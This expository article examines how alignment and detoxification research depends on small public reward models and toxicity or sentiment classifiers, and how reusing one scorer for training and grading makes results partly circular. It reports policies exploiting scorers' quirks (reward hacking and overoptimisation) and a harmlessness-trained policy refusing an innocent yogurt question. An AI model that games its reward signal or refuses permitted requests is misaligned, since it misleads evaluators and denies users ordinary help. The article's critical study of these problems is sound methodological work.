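# How much alignment research rests on small public reward classifiers

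## How a classifier's output becomes a research result

Alignment research tries to make language models behave as people want, for instance by answering questions usefully and declining dangerous requests. Having people judge every output is slow and expensive, so many papers measure success with scores that a second, smaller model gives to each response. The policy is the language model being trained or steered. A scorer is any model that gives a text a number, whether that number is used as a reward or reported as a result. The scorer is often a model that someone else trained and released publicly.

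In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that their training method, MAESTRO, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the earlier methods they compared it with. The policy was Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Helpfulness is the average score that one GPT-2 large model gave the policy's responses, and harmlessness is the average score from another. As they write in an appendix, "Each objective is defined operationally by the reward model that scores it." GPT-2 large dates from 2019 and has about 0.8 billion parameters. One scorer was trained on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons between responses, and the other on the harmless part. The same two models also supplied the reward during MAESTRO's training.

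The evidence that the two goals conflict also comes from these scorers. Lee and colleagues took responses from the policy before any reinforcement learning and checked how often the two GPT-2 models ranked a pair in the same order. The models agreed on about 26% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That may well reflect a real tension between being thorough and being safe, but it was measured only with these scorers.

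### What the number means

Both GPT-2 models are preference reward models. The training data for such a model consist of prompts, each with two responses and a mark for the one that people preferred. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the usual construction. A developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r. To connect that number to the human choices, the developer borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and assumes that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

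P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 77%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual human choice. The loss is 0.26 if the person chose A and 1.46 if the person chose B, in which case the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a finished model, is the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

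The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same 77%, so a score of 2.0 or zero means nothing on its own. When two methods answer the same prompts, any arbitrary offset cancels, so comparing their average scores is valid, but the size of the gap is still hard to interpret. If one method beats its rival by 1.5 points on every prompt, the scorer's implied preference for it is 82%. If it instead wins by 4 points on half the prompts and loses by 1 on the rest, its average lead is still 1.5, but the implied preference averages only 63%.

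An attribute classifier also returns one number per text, but it learns from single texts with labels such as "humorous" and "not humorous". Its raw output is a logit, z, which sigmoid(z) converts into a class probability. Here, zero means that the classifier gives even odds that the text has the property. Papers may average the probabilities or the logits, and the choice matters because a move from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points on the logit scale, slightly more than a move from 50% to 90%. Text that the classifier already rated as humorous can therefore still show large gains on that scale.

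Lee and colleagues use such a logit for a third axis, humour. They say this objective rewards brief, casual replies over long expository ones, and the humour instruction in the policy's prompt begins "keep it brief and casual". A reader who saw only the axis label would probably think it measured how funny the replies were.

### Three jobs for one scorer

A scorer can supply the reward in training. The policy writes a response, the scorer returns a number, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Usually the reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. As Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, write it, training maximises the average of

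r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_start the model before reinforcement learning and β the strength of the penalty. A scorer can also act on the policy less directly, by labelling or filtering the examples from which it learns.

The second job comes at decoding, when the policy generates text. In best-of-n, the policy writes n complete responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the scorer rates highest. Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier and steers the text as it grows, while the policy's weights stay as they were. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule for doing this token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

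score(token) = log π(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far + token).

The system then samples the next token in proportion to the exponential of this score. With w = 1, if one token's reward is 0.7 higher than another's, its odds relative to that token roughly double. This is awkward because r must rate an unfinished text, and methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate that rating. A training scorer is one used to train the policy, build its data or guide its decoding.

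The remaining use is grading, in which researchers run the finished system on test prompts, score the responses with the classifier and report the average. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics perform the same task, since both take generated text and return a measure of how good it is. The two research communities still work largely separately. In Gehrmann's citation analysis, less than 10% of references were from one field to the other.

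### From averages to a front

Multi-objective alignment needs more than one average score, because it trains or steers one system to serve different weightings of several goals, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness for one user and the reverse for another. MAESTRO puts the weighting into the prompt as a sentence ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and rewards the policy with the matching weighted sum of scores. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a separate copy of the policy on each scorer and then blends the copies' parameters in the desired proportions.

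Researchers compare such methods by varying the weight on each goal. Lee and colleagues use eleven weightings of two goals, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, and each weighting gives one point whose coordinates are the two average scores. The Pareto front is the set of results in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A weighting that scores (1, 1) is off the front if another scores (2, 2), but weightings that score (3, 1) and (1, 3) can both be on it. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so a published front contains the best points among the systems the researchers tested.

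Hypervolume summarizes a front in one number, the area (or volume, with three goals) that the front dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. For the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) and a reference point at (0, 0), the rectangles between the reference point and each point together cover an area of 6. On BeaverTails, a public dataset of mostly harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues report a harmless–helpful hypervolume of 10.59 for MAESTRO and 9.48 for the runner-up. The number depends on the choice of reference point, and conventions vary. Rame and colleagues, for example, measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so a lower hypervolume is better in their paper.

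### Why the grade is partly circular

Nothing prevents a single scorer from doing all three jobs:

```
TRAINING   policy writes a response
           → scorer returns a number
           → training makes high-scoring responses more likely

DECODING   trained policy writes 16 responses
           → the same scorer returns 16 numbers
           → the system keeps the highest-scoring response

GRADING    the system answers the test prompts
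           → the same scorer returns a number for each answer
           → the paper reports the average
```

Rewards-in-Context comes close to this. Yang and colleagues first scored the 160,000 examples in HH-RLHF with public harmlessness and helpfulness scorers, again GPT-2 models, and wrote the scores into the prompts so that the policy learned what a response with a given score looks like. The policy then generated 20,000 new responses. The researchers rated these with the same scorers, discarded every response that fell below the 70th percentile on every goal at once, and trained the policy on the rest. To evaluate the policy, they requested high scores in 2,000 test prompts and graded the answers with the same scorers. Those prompts came from a separate test set, which guards against memorised answers but not against a policy that has learned the scorers' quirks.

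A classifier's score can rise even when the responses don't improve. Suppose the score equals a response's true quality plus an error, and the policy writes 16 equally good responses. Keeping the highest-scoring one then selects only for error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the selected response scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. Grading with the same scorer would show that whole difference as a gain, while a second scorer with unrelated errors would on average show none. In practice responses differ in quality, so a measured gain combines better quality with selected error, and the training scorer alone cannot separate the two. Overoptimisation is the extreme case, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving.

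Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, measured the effect in machine translation, where automatic quality metrics serve as the scorer. They generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence with one model and used a metric to choose which to keep. Choosing with COMET raised the system's COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered its score on BLEURT, another learned metric, from 72.9 to 72.6. Choosing with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score to 74.3 and lowered the COMET score to 87.1. This disagreement alone doesn't show which metric is wrong, but Pombal and colleagues found similar distortions when they compared COMET with human ratings.

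In their other experiment, they used metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. On each metric, the system trained on that metric's selection scored highest, so the ranking among those systems is suspect. But on most metrics, including those not used for selection, all of these systems scored higher than one trained on a random sample, so the improvement was real, though its size was uncertain.

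When Lee and colleagues weighted harmlessness more heavily, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The scorer used in training rated these refusals highly, but a different harmlessness model, which had played no part in training, scored them lower. A model kept out of training is called a held-out scorer, and scoring the same outputs again with a different scorer is called an evaluator swap. Without the swap, the yogurt refusals would have counted as progress on harmlessness. MAESTRO kept its lead after the swap.

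Some researchers plan from the start to optimize with one scorer and evaluate with others. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in medical images, uses one model to supply the training reward and three models from other families to judge the consistency of the finished system's reasoning, because reusing the first would risk "circular evaluation". *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric only to choose among candidates, and evaluates the results with several others, plus human ratings for one language pair. Using a different scorer does not guarantee independence, though. Pombal and colleagues found that selection by one metric also inflates scores on metrics that correlate with it, which they trace to similar training data and architectures. Two reward models trained on HH-RLHF could easily share errors in the same way.

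### Which scorers and which papers

"Small" here means roughly 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, and "off-the-shelf" means that researchers downloaded the scorer or called it as a web service without retraining it. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses, is usually larger and slower. Much of the appeal of small scorers is their speed. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts a typical decision by a specialised model at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model that writes out its answer. Scoring the 20,000 responses in one round of Rewards-in-Context one after another takes about 17 minutes at 50 milliseconds each and about eleven hours at two seconds each.

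Dependence on public scorers is mostly an issue for academic papers that propose new methods. Companies that train commercial models often build reward models around their own policies and products, and Gehrmann notes that the best of these may stay undisclosed for that reason. A flaw in a public GPT-2 scorer is therefore weak evidence about how a large developer trains its models, but it bears much more directly on whether one published method beats another.

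## The preference reward models that recur, and how they spread

The two GPT-2 models that score MAESTRO come from a set of six public scorers that Yang and colleagues put together for Rewards-in-Context. Four are preference reward models and two are attribute classifiers. All six are on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model's weights with a description called a model card. The quality of these cards varies a lot, and one scorer has no card.

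### The GPT-2 pair and HH-RLHF

Both GPT-2 models learned from HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 161,000 training pairs and 8,500 test pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. Crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's language models and compared two possible replies as they went. For the helpful part, they asked for ordinary help and chose the more useful reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, and the dataset marks the less harmful reply as preferred. The harmless scorer therefore learned mostly from risky or hostile prompts, with few innocent questions where refusing would be the worse answer. This may partly explain why it rewarded refusals to discuss yogurt.

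Most open reward models trained on HH-RLHF use both parts of the dataset, but each model in this pair was trained on only one. Ray2333, the account that uploaded them to Hugging Face, reports test accuracies of 0.737 for the harmless model and 0.726 for the helpful one. Each model misorders roughly one pair in four, although the labels are too noisy for any scorer to get every pair right. The uploader also writes on both model cards that the accuracy "nearly matches other models with larger sizes", without naming those models or giving their scores. The cards give the accuracies to five decimal places, but the standard error would be about half a percentage point even if all 8,500 test pairs were used.

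The test pairs also come from the same collection as the training pairs. The accuracy therefore measures how well the scorers rank replies that Anthropic's models wrote in about 2022, not how well they rank replies from a Llama 2 policy trained for thousands of steps to raise its scores.

According to both cards, users should format text as HH-RLHF does, with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" before each speaker's words. If a researcher forgets the labels, the model still returns a number and the software gives no warning, so readers of the paper could not notice the mistake.

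### The other four scorers

A user called Tristan uploaded the scorer for summaries. According to Rame and colleagues, it was part of an effort to reproduce a 2020 OpenAI study in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. A high score means that people would probably prefer the summary. The model's Hugging Face page, *gpt2_reward_summarization*, has 510 megabytes of weights and a history of three commits, but no model card, stated accuracy or input format. At four bytes per parameter, the file holds about 127 million parameters, which matches the smallest GPT-2 and is about a sixth of the size of GPT-2 large. A different model with a similar name, *gpt2-summarization_reward_model*, does have a card, which gives that model's accuracy as 0.60 but has only "More information needed" where the training data should be described.

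OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, published *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* in February 2023. It is built on DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft model that processes text in both directions and does not generate it. The reward model has 435 million parameters, according to the comparison table in Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*. The project trained it on four datasets: HH-RLHF, the Reddit summary comparisons, comparisons of answers from WebGPT (an OpenAI model that searched the web), and a set of synthetic instructions. A high score means a better answer in a general sense that mixes usefulness with safety. The user passes the question and the answer as two separate inputs, without speaker labels.

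The accuracy of *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* depends heavily on the data. The model catalogue of PromptLayer, a software company, lists it as 61.6% on WebGPT, 71.5% on summaries and 99.9% on the synthetic set. The last figure is probably so high because the synthetic pairs are easy to tell apart. The 71.5% figure is the relevant one for a paper that uses the model to score summaries.

Even the documentation shows signs of copying. OpenAssistant demonstrates its reward model with a question from someone who has just left jail and the reply "Go back to jail you scum". The model card for the GPT-2 harmless model has the same question and reply, including a grammatical error in the question.

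The remaining two scorers are attribute classifiers. CogComp, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, built a faithfulness detector on BART, a 2019 language model from Facebook. Its score is the logit of the "faithful" class, which falls when a summary adds something the source doesn't support, but not when it leaves something out. Rame and colleagues trained one policy on this detector and another on Tristan's scorer, then had both summarise a Reuters story about mobs in Malawi who were killing suspected vampires. The summary from the policy trained on Tristan's scorer mentioned the vampires and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. The summary from the faithfulness policy was nine words about violence, panic and death, and didn't mention vampires. The last of the six scorers is humor-no-humor, which M. Dhiab uploaded in 2023 and which MAESTRO uses for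 its humour axis.

### From Rewarded soups to MAESTRO

In 2023, Rame and colleagues needed many different rewards to test their method of blending policies, so they downloaded scorers for five text tasks and used them as black boxes. Tristan's scorer and the BART detector covered summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts. Several OpenAssistant models covered answers to technical questions, movie reviews, and a "helpful assistant" task with HH-RLHF prompts.

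Some of these matches were loose. Tristan's scorer was trained on Reddit summaries but also graded news, and models trained to compare answers to questions were used to grade movie reviews of at most 32 tokens. The four scorers for the assistant task all measured whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in architecture and training procedure. A front between two of them shows how far two similar models disagree, which is quite different from a conflict between human values. This mattered little for the question Rame and colleagues were asking. Blending came close to training a new policy for each weighting, which takes much more compute. On Reddit summaries its hypervolume was 1.176 against 1.186, and on Reuters news 0.367 against 0.340, where lower is better.

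Yang and colleagues turned two of these tasks into the form that later papers use. For "Helpful Assistant" they kept the name, the dataset and the one-line description, but replaced the four overlapping scorers with scorers for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Lee and colleagues credit the two GPT-2 models to Yang and colleagues' paper. If that is right, Yang and colleagues made those models, which later authors treat as standard, for their own project.

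For "Reddit Summary", which has 14,900 posts, Yang and colleagues kept Tristan's scorer and the BART detector. They added the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, which Rame and colleagues had used for the assistant task, as a second measure of which summaries people prefer. The two preference scorers were trained on different datasets, as Yang and colleagues say, but OpenAssistant's four include the Reddit comparisons that Tristan's model was trained on, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

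In October 2026, Lee and colleagues still used five of the six scorers. They also reused much of the training setup: Llama 2 7B as the policy, 20,000 steps of supervised training at the same learning rate, the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the same limit of 128 tokens per response. The sixth scorer, OpenAssistant's, seems to have become the held-out scorer for helpfulness. It too was trained on HH-RLHF, so it is only partly independent of the scorers it checks.

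Lee and colleagues found that the two summary scorers rate responses almost independently, which leaves little trade-off for any method to trace. They still use the inherited summary task as one of their benchmarks for trade-offs.

### A LLaMA-7B scorer for guided decoding

Another reward model spread through work on reward-guided decoding. Khanov and colleagues (2024) released it with ARGS, one such decoding method. It is a LLaMA-7B model, about nine times the size of GPT-2 large. They also released a LLaMA-7B policy fine-tuned on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) reused both models.

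The reward model was trained on complete responses, and the methods that Xu and colleagues compared differ in how they handle unfinished ones. ARGS scores the partial text. Transfer-Q tries ten candidates for the next token, extends each by 20 tokens and scores the results, so it took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with under eight for ARGS. CARDS builds the response from short segments and uses the reward model to choose among them. For GenARM, Xu and colleagues trained a new reward model that scores a response by adding up a log-probability for each token, so a single pass gives the reward for every possible next token.

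Xu and colleagues used GPT-4, rather than either reward model, to compare responses to 300 HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4 rated GenARM's response above ARGS's on 65% of the prompts and ARGS's above GenARM's on 26%. This avoids the circularity of grading with the reward model used in training, but the public reward model still affects the comparison because all three older decoding methods relied on it and GenARM did not. Any weakness in that model would have held back all three.

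### The Beaver models as "oracles"

PKU-Alignment, a group at Peking University, published the BeaverTails dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also released two scorers of about 7 billion parameters under the name Beaver. The reward model gives higher scores to more helpful responses, and the cost model gives higher scores to more harmful ones, so researchers who plot harmlessness have to reverse the sign of the cost model's scores.

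*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used two pretrained scorers from this group as "oracles", meaning sources of answers that an experiment treats as correct. The PARM method extends GenARM to several goals by training one small guide that takes the user's weighting of those goals as an input. Lin and colleagues trained the guide on the human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and used it to steer Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. The PKU scorers only graded the responses, so they were strictly held out. PARM reached a hypervolume of 113.4, compared with 99.3 for GenARM and 69.8 for Rewarded soups. The word "oracle" still overstates the scorers' reliability, because the same group produced both the scorers and the guide's training labels, and a guide that picked up its annotators' habits could do well for that reason alone.

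Lin and colleagues took the idea of using these scorers as oracles from a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, not from GenARM, although GenARM includes an experiment with the same dataset and Alpaca policy. In that experiment, Xu and colleagues again used GPT-4 to compare each response with one from the original Alpaca. GenARM had a better front than Rewarded soups with both kinds of grader, so that result, at least, doesn't depend on the PKU scorers.

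PARM also connects this work to the tasks from Rewards-in-Context. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues followed Yang and colleagues and graded the Helpful Assistant task with three public scorers for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. HH-RLHF has no humour labels, so the scorers probably also labelled the guide's training pairs, which would mean they were used for training as well as grading. Lee and colleagues made the connection in the opposite direction, using the GPT-2 models to score responses to BeaverTails prompts.

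| Paper and task | What trains or guides the policy | What grades the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues, helpful assistant | Up to four OpenAssistant models | The same models |
| Yang and colleagues, Helpful Assistant | GPT-2 harmless and helpful models, humor-no-humor | The same models |
| Yang and colleagues, Reddit Summary | Tristan's GPT-2, OpenAssistant DeBERTa, BART detector | The same models |
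| Xu and colleagues, general preferences | Their own reward model; the ARGS LLaMA-7B model for older decoding methods | GPT-4 |
| Xu and colleagues, safety | Their own reward models | GPT-4 |
| Lin and colleagues, safety | Their own guide, trained on human labels | Two PKU models |
| Lee and colleagues, assistant tasks | GPT-2 harmless and helpful models, humor-no-humor | The same models, plus a check with held-out scorers |

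### Why each author copies

Reusing these scorers is sensible for an individual author, because a new method has to beat the known ones and reviewers will ask about Rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context. Leaving the shared setup is risky. Lee and colleagues tried to include MO-ODPO, a competing method from Google researchers, but had no code that would run in their setup. They rebuilt the method and tried a range of settings, but its front stayed collapsed. The original paper, which used a larger model and longer training, had reported a well-spread front. A reader can't tell from this whether the method is fragile or the rebuilt version is missing something.

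The scale of the experiments also encourages researchers to reuse existing reward models. Testing 11 weightings on 2,000 prompts produces 22,000 responses per method, so a paper comparing its method with five baselines has 132,000 to grade. Few academic groups could pay people to read that many. The baselines also take a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues used 1,477 GPU hours to train a separate policy for each of five weightings and 623 for Rewarded soups, compared with 153 for their own method. With that much work already required, few authors would also want to collect preference data and defend a new reward model.

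Downloaded weights also stay the same, so the GPT-2 harmless model will give a response the same score in five years. A company can change or withdraw a commercial model such as GPT-4, and then nobody can repeat the grading exactly.

Results from papers that use similar scorers are still only partly comparable. Yang and colleagues capped assistant responses at 128 tokens and Lin and colleagues at 2,048, so the scorers were rating very different texts. Hypervolumes can't be compared directly across papers either. Lee and colleagues set the reference point just below the lowest score that any tested method received on each goal, so adding one poor baseline can raise every method's hypervolume. Researchers therefore have to rerun older methods instead of copying numbers from an earlier table.

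Once researchers have the responses from every method, they could use another small scorer to grade each method's responses in minutes. The case for copying earlier papers' scorers is a good reason to keep them, but not to use them alone.

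## Toxicity and sentiment classifiers as measures of controlled generation

Researchers graded generated text with classifiers years before they began downloading preference reward models. In controlled text generation, a researcher steers a language model towards an attribute, such as positive sentiment or freedom from insults. A classifier then labels the outputs, and the main result is the share classified as having that attribute.

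Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, rewrote Yelp and Amazon reviews to flip their sentiment, and plain image captions to make them romantic or humorous. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the same data as their rewriting systems and used it to grade those systems.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) still relied on classifiers in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, where they asked for several attributes at once and averaged the classifiers' accuracy over them. To catch garbled text, they added perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model (GPT-2 large) predicts the output. Contrastive Prefix, a 2022 method, had the best average accuracy, 79.8%, with a perplexity of 82. ChatGPT, with five examples in its prompt, scored 54.0% with a perplexity of 18. ChatGPT may have missed the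 requested attributes more often, but the classifiers may also have favored Contrastive Prefix's phrasing, and accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Contrastive Prefix was tuned on reviews from the benchmark's own datasets, so it could pick up the phrasing that goes with each label there, and a classifier trained on similar reviews would reward that phrasing.

### One detoxification experiment

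The best-known test of this kind, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), measures how often a policy writes toxic text. It relies on Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. The service gives each submitted text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably drive people out of a discussion. The service's model was trained on comments from Wikipedia and from news sites such as the *New York Times*.

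Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a collection of web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half became the prompt. Perspective put 21,744 of the prompts above 0.5, which makes them "toxic" in the benchmark, and 77,272 below. The policy continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. If s(i, j) is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and there are N prompts, then

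expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ max[s(i, 1), …, s(i, 25)]

toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which max[s(i, 1), …, s(i, 25)] ≥ 0.5.

Suppose there were only two prompts, and the highest scores among their continuations were 0.7 and 0.4. The expected maximum toxicity would be 0.55 and the toxicity probability 0.5. Both metrics describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical output. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts. If every continuation had the same independent risk of being toxic, a risk of 2.6% would produce that figure.

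Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways of detoxifying GPT-2. Further training on non-toxic web pages lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.23. PPLM, an early form of reward-guided decoding, lowered it to 0.17. At each step, PPLM runs a small toxicity classifier on GPT-2's internal state and shifts that state to improve the classifier's score. This took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM. Drawing fewer continuations lowers the measured toxicity probability. If each continuation had a 2.6% risk of being toxic, an unmodified model would score 0.48 with 25 draws and 0.23 with 10. Unless the published figures correct for this, part of PPLM's lead comes from the smaller number of draws.

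In a footnote, Gehman and colleagues report that three of them labelled 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs to compare their own judgement with Perspective's. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 outputs, and the correlation with its scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 outputs. The samples are small, but the lower GPT-2 figures are the relevant ones because the benchmark is used to test machine text.

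The scores are also easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treat them as probabilities of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. In such a dataset, a text that scores 0.7 has a 70% probability of being toxic. If only 5% of a policy's outputs are toxic, but the outputs otherwise resemble Jigsaw's examples, the same score implies a probability of about 11%.

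### When people read the detoxified text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced automatic toxicity scores to nearly zero and then asked people to read the outputs. They used a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They removed pages with high Perspective scores from the training data, applied PPLM, and filtered the outputs during decoding. They used a separate classifier for the output filter to avoid both filtering and grading with Perspective. That classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a Jigsaw dataset, so it may share some of Perspective's errors. Together, the three methods cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

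For the human study, Welbl and colleagues chose 300 continuations per system. They oversampled those with high Perspective scores and corrected for this in the averages. At least three people rated each continuation. With few exceptions, systems with lower average Perspective scores also had lower average human toxicity ratings. This is good evidence that Perspective can detect large differences between systems, and that the detoxification was real.

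Agreement was much worse on the individual texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, people judged most of these harmless. This is partly because false alarms make up a larger share of a classifier's flags when fewer outputs are toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of outputs are toxic, about 18% of its flags are false alarms. If only 1% are toxic, about 71% are.

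The false alarms also followed a pattern. Among outputs of the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Jigsaw's own researchers had found years earlier that "I am a gay man" received a high toxicity score. A method that lowers the score further could do so largely by making the model mention gay people less often.

Welbl and colleagues also measured how filtering the training data affected the model's predictions. Their strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened for every group the researchers examined, but they worsened more for text about female actors than about male ones, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English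 than for tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same gap between dialects using harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and their equivalents in African-American English, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain it.

When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective's scores and the human ratings also ranked dialects in opposite orders. After filtering, the toxicity probability based on Perspective was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for the others, while the average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 samples per dialect, the human difference is well within the margin of error, so there could be a modest gap in either direction, but the human ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

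### A scorer that changes without notice

Perspective's scores could change at any time, unlike those of a downloaded model, because Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, ran the RealToxicityPrompts texts through Perspective again in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences that scored in the top quarter of the scale in 2020, only about 5,000 still did. The newer model may well be better, but the change is a problem when researchers compare old scores with new ones.

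HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had done this with 37 language models, scoring each when it joined the list. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank can change when another model's score does. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, though its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' results were so close that a small change in the scorer could move one past a dozen others. The least toxic models mostly kept their ranks.

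Papers on detoxification had the same problem because they often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. UDDIA, published only months before the study, had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% with the newer model. A paper that copied the published figure and scored its own method's outputs with the newer model would have given that method an unearned advantage of almost ten points. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every method's outputs together, which works only if earlier authors released their text and the service is still running.

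### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and reduced demand for a standalone tool.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They classed 61 as using it to evaluate language models and another 29 as using it to filter training data. These counts show wide use, but not Perspective's share of all language model research, because the search covered only papers connected with it. The review also gives examples of circular grading, including DExperts, a 2021 decoding method for which Perspective supplied training labels and then graded the output.

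Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and released them. Researchers can use this archive to check how closely a new classifier follows Perspective on the same texts. The archive has no scores for new texts, so a researcher comparing a method from 2027 with one from 2021 will need the 2021 method's outputs and a different scorer for both.

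None of the likely replacements solves all of these problems. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, has downloadable weights, so its scores can stay fixed. But it was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions and uses their definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author meant. OpenAI's moderation service is free and covers 13 categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name users call. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight language models that check text against a written policy, so two papers could use the same model with different policies and both call the result toxicity. The review doesn't count how many recent detoxification papers have moved to each of these tools. For new evaluations, it recommends human labels where possible, or calibrated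 open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

### A sentiment classifier as the true reward

Sentiment classifiers have also substituted for human preference in tests of training algorithms. The most influential example is *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, now a very common way to train a policy on preference pairs.

DPO starts from the usual objective, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible policy for that objective has a known form:

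π(y | x) is proportional to π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on differences in reward. If people preferred response A to response B, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β log [π(A | x) / π_start(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_start(B | x)]).

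The policy can therefore learn from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to test this on a goal they could measure exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on IMDb film reviews and prompted it with the first two to eight tokens of a review. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, which gave six pairs per prompt and 150,000 pairs in total. In each pair, the preferred text was the one that a public classifier, sentiment-roberta-large-english, rated as more likely to be positive. They treated this classifier as the true reward after finding the default classifier for the task somewhat inaccurate.

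The researchers compared DPO with several methods, including two versions of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One version learned a reward model from the preference pairs, and the other received the classifier's scores directly. Across 22 training runs, they measured the average classifier score and the distance from the starting model. DPO scored highest at every distance, even against the version of PPO that used the classifier's scores.

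This design can validly use the same classifier to label the pairs and grade the policies, because the classifier defines the goal and the experiment measures how efficiently each algorithm optimises for it. At a given distance from the starting model, no policy can score higher than the exact optimum for the classifier's reward. The second version of PPO fell short of that optimum although it had the right reward, so the problem must lie in the optimisation, which includes the implementation and its settings.

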